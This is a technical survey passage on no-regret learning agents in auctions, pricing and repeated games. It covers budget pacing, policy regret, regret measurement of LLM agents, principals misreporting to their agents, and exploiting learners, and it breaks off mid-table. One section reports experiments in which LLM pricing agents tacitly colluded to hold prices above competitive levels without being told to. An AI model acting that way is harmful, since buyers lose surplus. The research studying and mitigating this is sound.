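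Another remedy is to penalize delay. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023) studies agents that can hold jobs back and incur a penalty for jobs they don't finish in time. If the penalty is large enough, every coarse correlated equilibrium is stable.

### Budgets that run down

Budgets link rounds in a different way, because money a bidding agent spends now is not available later. They also make the usual measure of welfare too demanding, because an agent that values an item at 100 but has only 1 to spend is hard to distinguish in an auction from an agent that values the item at 1.

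Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which counts the value of what an agent wins only up to its budget:

liquid welfare = Σᵢ min(Bᵢ, total value of what agent i wins).

An agent with a budget of 10 that wins items worth 30 adds 10 to the total, whatever it paid for them.

Advertising platforms offer agents that spread a budget over time by scaling down their bids, which is called pacing. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) analyse a simple version in which the agent bids its value divided by 1 + m. After each round, the agent raises m if it spent more than its target, which is its average budget per round, and lowers m if it spent less, but never below zero. With a budget of 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, the target is 0.1. If the agent pays 0.4 and its step size is 0.05, m rises by 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.015. If it pays nothing, m falls by 0.005.

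If every agent bids like this, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, apart from an error that becomes negligible per round. The guarantee doesn't require bids to converge, and it covers first-price auctions, second-price auctions and the usual auctions for ranked advertising positions. Agents' values may be correlated within a round, but each round's values must be drawn from the same distribution, independently of other rounds.

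Low regret alone does not guarantee high welfare. Gaitonde and colleagues show that in repeated second-price auctions with budgets, no-regret agents can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the optimal liquid welfare. In their simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, the Adam algorithm lowered agents' regret faster than the simple pacing rule but produced less liquid welfare.

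First-price auctions are safer. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) compares what each agent earns with what it would have earned by bidding the best fixed fraction of its value until its money ran out. If each agent earns at least 1/γ of that benchmark, the optimal liquid welfare is at most about (γ + 1/2) times the actual liquid welfare when γ is large. For γ = 1 the bound is 2.41, so agents achieve at least 41% of the optimum, and this assumption alone cannot guarantee more than 50%. The result holds for any algorithms that meet the condition, even if the agents' values change arbitrarily from round to round.

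But with arbitrary values, no algorithm can ensure γ = 1. Suppose an agent can afford only one item. It can buy one now for a gain of 0.1 or wait for one that would bring a gain of 1 but may never come. Either choice can turn out far from the best. Fikioris and Tardos give an algorithm that achieves γ = T/B for a budget of B over T rounds when values are at most 1. With a budget of 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, γ is 4, and the guarantee falls to roughly a fifth of the optimal liquid welfare.

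Gaitonde and colleagues report that Brendan Lucier and others later extended the guarantee of one half to agents that must also earn a minimum return on what they spend. Like the original result, the extension requires every agent to use a particular pacing algorithm.

### Opponents that respond

External regret leaves out how the others would have responded to a different action. Policy regret includes these responses. It is

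max over strategies π of Σₜ uₜ(π) − the agent's actual total payoff,

where uₜ(π) is what the agent would have earned in round t if it had followed π from the start and the others had responded to that by their own rules.

The two measures disagree in the earlier dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each agent 1, mutual defection pays 0.01, and a lone defector gets 1.01 while the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. These are the totals over 100 rounds:

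| Agent's play | Actual payoff | Best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves | Best fixed action if the opponent responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | 100 |

An agent that always defects earns only 2 but has no external regret, so by that measure it does better than an agent that always cooperates and earns 100. The order reverses when the comparison includes the opponent's responses.

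*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of policy regret for repeated games. Earlier versions for games compared an agent only with fixed actions and assumed that opponents hardly reacted to recent moves. The new version also compares the agent with strategies that react to past play and change over time. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two agents that play tit-for-tat each earn 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection. Their regret vanishes by the new measure, although their external regret does not.

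No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent might cooperate forever after one opening move and never after the other. The agent cannot know in advance which move leads to cooperation, and it cannot recover from choosing the wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how strongly players can react to the distant past and how much the comparison strategy can vary over time.

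Even then, minimising the regret is computationally hard, because a change of strategy affects payoffs through all the later responses. One algorithm assumes access to a solver for such problems, another minimises a simpler approximation, and a third is for opponents that change their strategies slowly. If all players can keep their regret low, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where cooperation pays best but is risky because the other player may not cooperate, agents that minimised the new regret could reach more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

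Having no policy regret does not guarantee good welfare in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that defect whatever the other does also have no policy regret, because neither could have made the other cooperate. The smoothness proof doesn't carry over, since it depends on how each agent would have done against the others' actual moves.

Welfare can even be lower when agents have no policy regret than when they have no external regret. Suppose two agents each decide in every round whether to publish their test results. Publishing is worth 0.1 to the agent's own principal and 1 to the other's. Agents without external regret almost always publish, and each earns about 1.1 per round. But suppose each agent publishes only in every tenth round, and stops altogether if the other deviates. Each then earns 0.11 per round on average. An agent that always published would soon earn only 0.1,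 because the other would stop. Neither agent has policy regret in the long run, yet welfare is a tenth of what it could be. Sellers' pricing agents can use similar threats to keep prices high.

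## Whether AI agents have low regret, and why pricing agents can still collude

Every guarantee for learning agents assumes low regret. We can sometimes check whether AI agents meet this condition from a record of their play.

### Estimating regret from a log of play

To estimate an agent's regret, we need to know what each of its actions would have cost in every round, given what the others did. Suppose 18 agents each choose between a left and a right road every day, and a road with n cars costs each of its drivers 210 + 10n. This is one agent's log for four days:

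| Day | Others on left | Others on right | Agent's choice | Cost of left | Cost of right | Cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | Right | 290 | 320 | 320 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | Left | 360 | 250 | 360 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | Right | 260 | 350 | 350 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | Right | 340 | 270 | 270 |
| Total | | | | 1,250 | 1,190 | 1,300 |

Always taking the right road, the better fixed choice, would have saved 110 over the four days, so external regret is 27.5 per day. Swap regret is higher, at 40 per day, because taking right instead of left on day 2 would have saved 110 and taking left instead of right on the other three days would have saved another 50. If the agent had known the best road each morning, its total would have been only 1,070, a saving of 57.5 per day. Some experiments report this last measure. It is never lower than external regret, so a low value is good evidence for the welfare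 guarantee, but a high value does not show whether the guarantee holds.

In an auction, regret also depends on how much a win is worth to the bidder, which the log does not contain. Hartline reviews a method, published in 2015 by Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos, that finds every combination of value and regret consistent with a bidder's record.

Suppose an advertiser paid $20 for 40 clicks. A higher fixed bid would have brought 60 clicks for $40, and a lower one 20 clicks for $6. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 clicks it would have gained with the higher bid were worth at most the extra $20, and the 20 it would have lost with the lower bid were worth at least the $14 saved. A click is therefore worth between $0.70 and $1. But if the higher bid would have cost only $30 in total, a click would have to be worth both at most $0.50 and at least $0.70. That is impossible,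 so the advertiser has regret, and it is at least $2 whatever a click is worth. Principals who know their own values can calculate their agents' regret directly, but the platform can only narrow it down in this way.

### What language models do

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models choose between actions after seeing the past losses of every action. The prompts did not mention regret. The models were mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3 for comparison. They faced random losses, losses that followed a trend, six well-known two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 random games with three or four players.

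Park and colleagues tested in two ways whether regret was vanishing. One test counts how often average regret falls from one round to the next. The other fits total regret to a power of the number of rounds and checks whether the exponent is below 1. By these tests, the models had vanishing regret in most cases. In the games, their regret was often lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms.

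A model can pass these tests and still learn slowly. Over 500 rounds of uniformly random losses, GPT-4o's exponent was 0.85, compared with 0.6 for one of the standard algorithms. If those trends continued, GPT-4o would need about 100 times as many rounds to halve its average regret, and the algorithm about six times as many. (For runs this long, the researchers gave GPT-4o only each action's total past loss.)

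The models also failed in some simple cases. In one, an adversary gave a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions GPT-4 had made more likely, and 0 to the other. An agent that puts 70% probability on one action then loses an average of 7 per round, although always playing the better of the two actions would have lost 5 or less on average. In another case, the better action alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. GPT-4 easily handled a version without noise by identifying the pattern, but with noise Park and colleagues could not rule out that its regret grew in proportion to time. GPT-4 Turbo failed in the same two cases.

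Their remedy was to train a model on regret itself. The training samples many sequences of losses, calculates the model's regret on each and gives extra weight to those with the highest regret, without needing labels for the right actions. Small models trained this way had low regret in both cases where GPT-4 failed, though GPT-4 still did better in repeated games. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the theory to swap regret. For a very small network, it shows that training on external regret can produce a known no-regret rule, and that the type of regret used in training determines whether such agents approach coarse correlated or correlated equilibria. Neither paper shows that this training works for a large commercial model.

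How an agent sees its history can matter as much as the model it runs. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose roads for 40 rounds, with the costs in the table above. They varied whether agents saw a full transcript or a summary, payoffs or regrets, and everyone's choices or only their own.

With full transcripts, the agents tended to crowd onto the same road, leaving only about 15% of them on the emptier one. With summaries, the emptier road carried about 40%, and regret, measured against each round's best road, was four to five times lower. Crowding raises the average cost, which is 340 if 15 agents take one road and 3 the other, compared with 300 for an even split.

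In a second network, a bridge joined the two routes, and taking it was never worse for an agent than the alternatives. On average, 4.7 of the 18 agents used the bridge when they saw transcripts with payoffs and everyone's choices, compared with 17.7 when they saw summaries of their own choices and regrets. The average was 13.9 with exponential weights and 14.8 in an earlier experiment with people. This network is an example of Braess's paradox, because each agent's cost is 360 when everyone uses the bridge but 300 when agents split evenly between the two original routes. The formats that lowered regret here generally also lowered the agents' payoffs.

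Other experiments help explain the remaining regret. In tasks where an agent sees only the payoff of the action it takes, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Google's Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it still took the action that had looked best so far. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning lowered the regret of two smaller Gemma models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found no sign of learning when GPT-4o bid in 15 rounds of first-price or second-price auctions. In the first-price auction, its bids were on average 0.2523 away from the optimal bid in the first five rounds and 0.2524 away in the last five. If an agent's mistakes lose it money and do not shrink, its regret will not vanish.

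A newer model did better in very small games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to predict its opponent's play, then checked whether the best reply to that prediction would have earned more than the model's own play. The best reply would have earned more in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% of trials with three.

Some models have low regret in some settings, but a principal cannot assume that an agent will. Most of these measurements are of models from 2024, and current ones may well do better. The longest experiment had 500 rounds, far fewer than many of the theoretical bounds require, and changing the format of the history changed the result. It is safer to measure regret in the setting where the agent will work.

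### A market with two sellers

Pricing agents raise a different problem, because they can do well for their principals by not minimising regret. Most experiments use the same model of a market. Two sellers offer similar products, each sets a price every round, and buyers mostly choose the cheaper one. The share of buyers who choose seller i is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)],

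where a is the quality of each product, a₀ is the value of buying nothing, and a lower μ makes buyers more sensitive to price. This is called logit demand. Seller i earns (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost of one unit.

The usual values are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1. Sellers that compete each charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per round, while sellers acting as a monopoly would each charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34. The monopoly price is hard to keep, because one seller could earn 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.93.

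In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices. The algorithms did not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) report that the algorithms typically gained about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, which in this market means a profit of about 0.30 per seller.

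Language models do the same. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Sara Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiment of this kind. As described in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 agents played the two-seller game for 300 rounds with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could see recent prices and their own short notes. Nobody mentioned coordination, but prices soon rose above the competitive level. How far they rose depended on seemingly harmless details of the prompt. The agents' notes included concerns about starting a price war.

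Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and newer models, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with as little reasoning as possible. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four ran the same model, the sellers captured these shares of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit:

| Model run by all four sellers | Share of the profit gap |
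|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT sellers did not compete either. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too few people bought.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Markets that mixed Gemini sellers with others were more collusive than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept its prices the highest. Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less and took more of the profit than Gemini did. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. The principal whose agent raises the price may therefore not be the one who profits, and Lee points out that this matters for rules that assign liability by conduct.

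There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations which found that, in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

### How agents without external regret can collude

Agents that hold a steady monopoly price have high external regret. In Lee's market, each of four such sellers earns 0.20 per round, but one that charged 1.50 would earn 0.34 if the others kept their prices. Its regret is at least 0.14 per round, or 70% of its profit. It may still have no policy regret, which accounts for how opponents would have responded to a different price.

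Low external regret does not rule out collusion. Nisan and Zerah prove that some no-external-regret agents can sustain arbitrarily high prices by moving between two high prices together. In their simulations of the two-seller market, though, exponential weights and another standard no-regret algorithm converged to competitive prices.

The proof uses a market where every buyer must buy from one of two sellers. Production costs nothing, and μ is 1. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r earns p/(1 + exp(p − r)), and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in ten of every eleven rounds and 30 in the other. They split the buyers equally, so each earns 1.5 in the rounds priced at 3 and 15 in the round priced at 30, an average of about 2.73 per round. At the competitive price, each would earn 1 per round.

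No fixed price does better. A seller who always charges just below 3 wins somewhat more buyers in the ordinary rounds but gives up nearly all the profit in the expensive one, and earns about 1.66 on average. A seller who always charges about 26.75 wins nearly every buyer in the expensive round but sells almost nothing in the others, and earns 2.34 on average. Neither seller has any external regret, even though the average price is 5.45. For a higher target price, Nisan and Zerah choose a still higher second price and make it rarer.

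These sellers do have swap regret. If a seller had undercut each of the two prices separately, it would have earned about 1.03 more per round, nearly all of it from the rounds at the higher price.

### Learners that cannot collude

To rule out such patterns, Nisan and Zerah impose a condition that most sensible learners already meet. They call an action δ-dominated up to round t if a single other action would have done strictly better in at least a share 1 − δ of the rounds so far. For example, if a price of 3.5 would have done better than a price of 4 in all but 50 of 10,000 rounds, the price of 4 is 0.5%-dominated.

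A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays such actions. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be some δ > 0 such that, against any opponents and over enough rounds, the expected share of rounds in which the learner plays a δ-dominated action is at most ε.

Two domination-avoiding sellers cannot sustain the pattern of 3 and 30. A price of 26.75 earns more than 30 whichever of its two prices the rival charges, so the sellers stop charging 30. Once neither charges 30, undercutting 3 also earns more than charging 3 in every round.

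The general proof repeats this step. Suppose both sellers in the same market can charge 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4. The table compares matching the rival's price with charging 0.5 less:

| Rival's price | Profit from matching it | Profit from charging 0.5 less |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

A seller that charges 4 would do better with 3.5 whatever its rival charges, so both sellers learn to avoid 4. They then learn to avoid 3.5 for the same reason. At first, 3 is the best reply to a rival that charges 4. But once neither seller charges more than 3, a seller always does better with 2.5 than with 3, so both learn to avoid 3 as well. The process stops at 2.5 because undercutting no longer raises profit. The sellers also learn to avoid 1 and 1.5, because raising the price is always better, which leaves only 2 and 2.5.

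Nisan and Zerah prove that two domination-avoiding sellers with logit demand spend almost all rounds within two price steps of the competitive price. More generally, they prove that in any finite game with any number of players, domination-avoiding learners almost stop playing the actions that can be eliminated by repeatedly deleting any action that is always worse than another.

This broad class includes all mean-based learners, every algorithm that guarantees vanishing swap regret, and exponential weights with a learning rate that falls over time, which is not mean-based. But the property that protects buyers from the sellers also prevents useful cooperation, as in the earlier dilemma, where all these learners end up defecting.

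### Why foresight makes collusion possible

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms used the previous round's prices, but that memory alone does not explain the collusion. Nisan and Zerah prove that an agent that runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each possible set of recent prices is still domination-avoiding overall.

Q-learning differs by adding expected future profit to the profit of the current round. In the usual two-seller market, cutting the price from 1.93 to 1.66 raises a seller's profit by about 0.07 for one round. If the rival responds with even one round at the competitive price, the seller loses about 0.11 compared with continued collusion. An agent that has learned this will keep its price high, although the lower price would have earned more against the rival's actual price in every round. A domination-avoiding learner cannot keep its price high in this way, because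 it abandons any action that repeatedly earns less in the current round than another action would.

Language models can plan ahead too, and Fish and colleagues and Lee both instructed their agents to maximise long-run profit. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language-model agents tended to cooperate rather than converge to a Nash equilibrium when the prompt made clear that there were many rounds and that both sides could gain. They caution that the result depends on the prompt and the model. Whether such cooperation is welcome depends on who else it affects.

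### One seller that does not play along

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens when most sellers use far-sighted AI agents but one sets prices by a simple rule. The N sellers have no production costs and choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can keep the price at 1. Then one principal goes back to setting prices by hand, which the paper models as no-regret learning.

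If that seller had earned no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N. This bound is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred.

The argument is simplest for a seller that earns at most an equal share, 1/N, in equilibrium. Because this is an equilibrium, the seller cannot earn more than 1/N by switching to no-regret learning, apart from a negligible error. After the switch it has no regret, so no fixed price p would have earned it more than 1/N either. A fixed price of p wins whenever all the rivals charge more than p, so they can all do so in at most a share 1/(Np) of the rounds. Adding up these limits over all values of p gives the bound on the average price.

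If M sellers switch at the same time, the bound is M/exp(M − 1), regardless of which sellers switch or what the AI agents do. The bound is 0.41 for three sellers and 0.09 for five. It is the mirror image of the earlier lower bound on the price that no-regret bidders with equal values pay in a first-price auction.

With only two sellers, the bound for a single switch is 0.85, so prices can stay high. Collina and colleagues also show that agents can keep the price high with any number of sellers if they recognise which seller has switched and change their strategies accordingly. The single-switch result therefore holds only when the other agents are not prepared to respond to a switch in this way.

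### Who pays for high prices

In the market where everyone must buy, the pattern of 3 and 30 doesn't reduce total welfare if welfare includes the buyers. The same number of buyers get the same products at the same production cost as under competition. They pay 5.45 per round instead of 2, and the extra 3.45 goes to the sellers. A guarantee of 100% of maximum welfare would therefore hold even as the buyers became steadily poorer.

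Leaving out the buyers makes the measure worse. They are not players in the pricing game, so the sum of the players' payoffs is just the sellers' profit. The monopoly price maximizes that sum, so anyone trying to raise it would be helping the agents collude. In the usual two-seller market, competing sellers achieve 66% of the maximum, while Q-learning sellers achieve about 90%.

When buyers can decide not to buy, high prices also reduce total welfare, because some people go without a product that they value at more than its cost. We can calculate the loss for Lee's four-seller market with the standard formula for buyers' surplus under logit demand, μ · ln(Σᵢ exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)):

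| | All charge the competitive price, 1.33 | All charge the monopoly price, 2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Sellers' profit | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Total welfare | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| People who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |

The highest possible total, reached when every price equals cost, is also about 1.35. Complete collusion therefore still achieves 86% of the optimal welfare, which is above most of the guarantees for learning agents, even though buyers lose about 65% of their surplus. Checking a welfare guarantee would not reveal this collusion, but comparing prices with the competitive level would.

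Prices above the monopoly level, as in Lee's GPT markets, can harm both sellers and buyers. If all four sellers charged 2.70, they would earn about as much as under competition, but 80% of people would buy nothing and the buyers' surplus would fall to 0.05. Total welfare would be 29% of the optimum.

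## Principals who misreport to their own agents, and opponents who exploit them

The welfare guarantee applies to the payoffs that the agents pursue, and an agent usually gets these from its principal. For example, an advertiser enters how much a click is worth and leaves the bidding to software. The advertiser can sometimes do better by entering a false value.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) treats the choice of what to report as a game among the principals. Each principal reports its preferences to its own agent, the agents play many rounds by no-regret learning, and each principal receives its average payoff under its true preferences. An agent with low regret responds well to the other agents, but the other agents also respond to what it does. A principal can therefore gain from a false report that changes how the other agents learn to play.

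### Bidding agents in two kinds of auction

In a second-price auction, people who bid for themselves can do no better than bid their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show that when exponential-weights agents bid for them, people can gain by misreporting their values to those agents.

Suppose two principals report values of 1 and 0.5. The agent with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. Its rival then loses every auction no matter what it bids, so all its bids earn 0 and its learning algorithm stops changing the weights on them. The rival's bids stay spread out between 0 and 0.5 instead of settling at 0.5. In simulations, the winner paid about 0.27 on average.

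Suppose principal A's true value is 0.4 and principal B's is 0.5. If both report truthfully, A's agent loses and A gains nothing. If A reports 1, its agent wins at an average price of about 0.27, and A gains about 0.13 per round.

In a first-price auction, A has no reason to lie. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents' play settles into a stable distribution, the agent with the higher reported value almost always wins and pays about the lower reported value. To see why the price rises that far, suppose the lowest bid either agent still used was 0.2. That bid could win only in a tie. A slightly higher bid would do better against a rival's bid of 0.2 and no worse against any other. A mean-based learner abandons such a bid of 0.2, so the lowest bids rise until they are close to the lower value. With truthful reports, B therefore wins at about 0.4. If A reports 1, its agent wins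 but pays about 0.5, so A loses 0.1 per round. B can't gain by lying either, because every report above 0.4 wins at the same price.

The proof does need play to settle. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that exponential weights doesn't require this assumption, and their simulations agree.

If both principals misreport in the second-price auction, there are many equilibria. In each, one principal reports the highest value it can, and its agent wins and pays about half of the other's report. The loser can't profitably outbid the winner, because it would have to pay at least about half of the winner's very high report. But the winner need not be the principal with the higher true value. A principal with a value of 0.01 can win against one with a value of 1, as long as the loser's report is below about 0.02. Welfare is then optimal by the reported values but only 1% of the optimum by the true ones.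 The earlier guarantee of one half for second-price auctions requires that agents not overbid, and an agent given only an exaggerated value overbids relative to the true one.

Misreporting can also change who gets the value without changing the total. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other, between two advertisers who both value a click at 1. In equilibrium, one advertiser reports the highest possible value and the other reports about 0.54. The platform gets 11% of the welfare, compared with 31% under truthful reports, and the advertisers keep the rest. Total welfare doesn't change, because each slot is worth the same to both advertisers. Each advertiser would like to be the one that exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

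### Firms that understate their costs

Outside auctions, false reports can hurt the principals while raising total welfare. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms' agents choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. With truthful reports, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36 per round.

If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. The rival's agent learns to cut its output to 1/8, and the firm that lied earns 1/32, which is 12.5% more than if it had told the truth. The rival has the same incentive to lie. In equilibrium both firms report a cost of 2/5, both agents produce 1/5, and each firm earns only 1/50.

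Buyers benefit from the lower price. Their surplus is half the square of the total quantity, so we can calculate the whole effect:

| | Truthful reports | Equilibrium reports | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' combined profit | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Total welfare | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Lying raises total welfare from 89% to 96% of the optimum, while the firms' profits fall by 28%.

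Misreporting sometimes benefits all the principals. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, one principal has an action that is better for it whatever the other principal does. By overstating the payoff of its other action, it can make its agent play that action instead. The rival's agent then learns a reply that leaves both principals better off than if the first had reported honestly. In a third class of games, which resemble matching pennies, each principal usually has a reason to lie, but if both lie in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

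### When a limit on bids rewards exaggeration

A principal may also misreport because its agent doesn't do the best it could with a true report. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives an exact measure of this incentive. Hold the other agents' behaviour fixed, and call an action reachable if some report would make the agent take it. The agent's within-range regret is

W = (true payoff of the best reachable action) − (true payoff of the action that follows a truthful report).

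A principal effectively chooses a reachable action when it chooses a report, so the most it can gain by misreporting is W. Reporting truthfully is therefore optimal exactly when it produces the best reachable action.

Suppose an agent bids in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 300. The best bid is then half the principal's value. For a value of 200, a bid of 100 wins a third of the time and earns 33.3 on average. Now suppose a rule limits bids to 40% of the reported value. If the principal honestly reports 200, the agent bids 80 and earns 32 on average, which is 4% less. If the principal overstates its value by 25% and reports 250, the agent can bid 100 again, and the principal avoids the loss.

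Dube describes this as a conflict among three properties. A constraint is binding if an honest report no longer produces the best action. It is truthful if honest reporting is still optimal, and it preserves capability if some report still produces the best action. No constraint can have all three properties when there is a single best action. If some report still produces that action and honest reporting is optimal, an honest report must produce it, so the constraint is not binding. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful to anyone who writes bidding rules. The 40% rule is not truthful. A fixed limit of 40 on every bid would not preserve capability, since no report could then produce a bid of 100.

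Dube tested this with 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in the same auction. Each model received a reported value and chose a bid. Dube then reduced the part of any bid above 40 to 40% of its size, without telling the model. Inflating the report raised the principal's earnings on average with every model. Seventeen models bid half the reported value each time, up to the maximum of 300. With a true value of 200, a principal using one of them would earn 29.0 by reporting honestly and 33.3 by reporting 375.

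Much of this result follows arithmetically from the limit, because the experiment applied it after the model had chosen. The result shows that the models bid sensibly, but not that any provider's own restrictions create the same incentive. A comparison of five models is more informative about design. When they could choose from a list of permitted bids that included half the reported value, four of them chose half, and honest reporting became optimal. GPT-4o chose three quarters, so its principal would gain by understating the value. When Dube instead told the models the formula for the reduction, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 almost fully corrected for it, while the other three overcorrected.

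The identity holds the other agents' actions fixed, but in the two-firm example, the gain comes from the rival's agent learning to produce less. To apply the identity there, we have to treat a strategy for the whole repeated game as one action and include the rival's responses to it, as policy regret does. An agent with no external regret can therefore still leave its principal with a reason to misreport.

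### What the guarantee says about true welfare

A limit on exaggeration preserves part of the guarantee in auctions. Suppose the agents achieve at least a share ρ of the best possible reported welfare, and every report lies between the true value and k times that value. What the agents win is then truly worth at least 1/k of its reported value, and the best reported welfare is at least as high as the best true welfare. Therefore

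true welfare ≥ (ρ/k) · true optimum.

In a first-price auction, inflating reports by up to 25% lowers the welfare guarantee from 63% to about 51%. If all bidders for a single item inflate by the same factor, no welfare is lost, because the order of their values stays the same.

Without such a limit, the result depends on the game among the principals. In the examples so far, true welfare ranges from 1% of the optimum in a second-price auction to 100% in the auction for two advertising slots. The smoothness proof doesn't extend to the principals, because a principal that changes its report also changes how the other agents play.

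Constraints on agents can affect welfare too. Dube proves that if each agent has one reachable action that is best whatever the others do, a constraint that keeps that action reachable changes the reports but not the equilibrium outcome. Otherwise the constraint can remove a good equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two agents get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hunting a hare always yields 3. An agent that expects its partner to choose stag or hare with equal probability does best by hunting a hare. A rule that forbids stag hunting therefore leaves that agent's best action available but lowers the highest equilibrium welfare from 8 to 6. Dube leaves open what happens to welfare when all the principals inflate their reports.

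### Opponents that plan against a learner

Even if a principal reports honestly, an opponent that knows how the principal's agent learns can exploit that knowledge. The natural benchmark for what the opponent can earn is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, before the other player responds. The firm that reported a cost of 3/8 earned exactly its Stackelberg value, because its false report had the same effect as a commitment.

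Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a planner can earn nearly its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner under mild assumptions. Against a mean-based learner it can sometimes earn much more. Their example is a game like this one, with the planner's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
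| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's Stackelberg value is 0. The planner earns 2 only if it plays Down and the learner plays Right, but a learner that knew the planner's strategy would play Right only if the planner played Up at least half the time. The planner would then earn 0 or less on average.

Over 10,000 rounds, the planner can instead play Up 5,000 times and then Down 5,000 times. The learner first settles on Left, whose total reaches 50. Within 50 rounds of the switch to Down, Left loses its lead to Right, whose total is 0. Middle's total is still near −5,000 and takes the rest of the game to catch up. The learner therefore plays Right in nearly all of the last 4,950 rounds, and the planner earns about 9,900, or almost 1 per round.

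The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But in the rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 1 each time. Its swap regret is therefore about 0.5 per round.

### A seller that takes almost everything

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a seller can gain by exploiting a no-regret buyer. In its example, the buyer draws a new value for an item each round. The value is 1/4 half of the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. A fixed price earns the seller at most 1/4 per round.

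Suppose the seller instead gives the item away in the first half of the rounds and charges 1 in the second half. The buyer's agent is mean-based and learns separately for each value. When the value is 1/2, buying gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses the same amount in the second, so the agent keeps buying until the end. When the value is 1/4, the agent stops buying two thirds of the way through, when its losses have cancelled its earlier gains. The seller earns an average of 1/3 per round.

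With a more elaborate series of offers, the seller can take nearly the whole value. Each offer starts out cheap and later becomes expensive, and the seller times the changes so that the agent always has an offer that looks good on past results. We can calculate how each plan divides the value per round:

| Seller's plan | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
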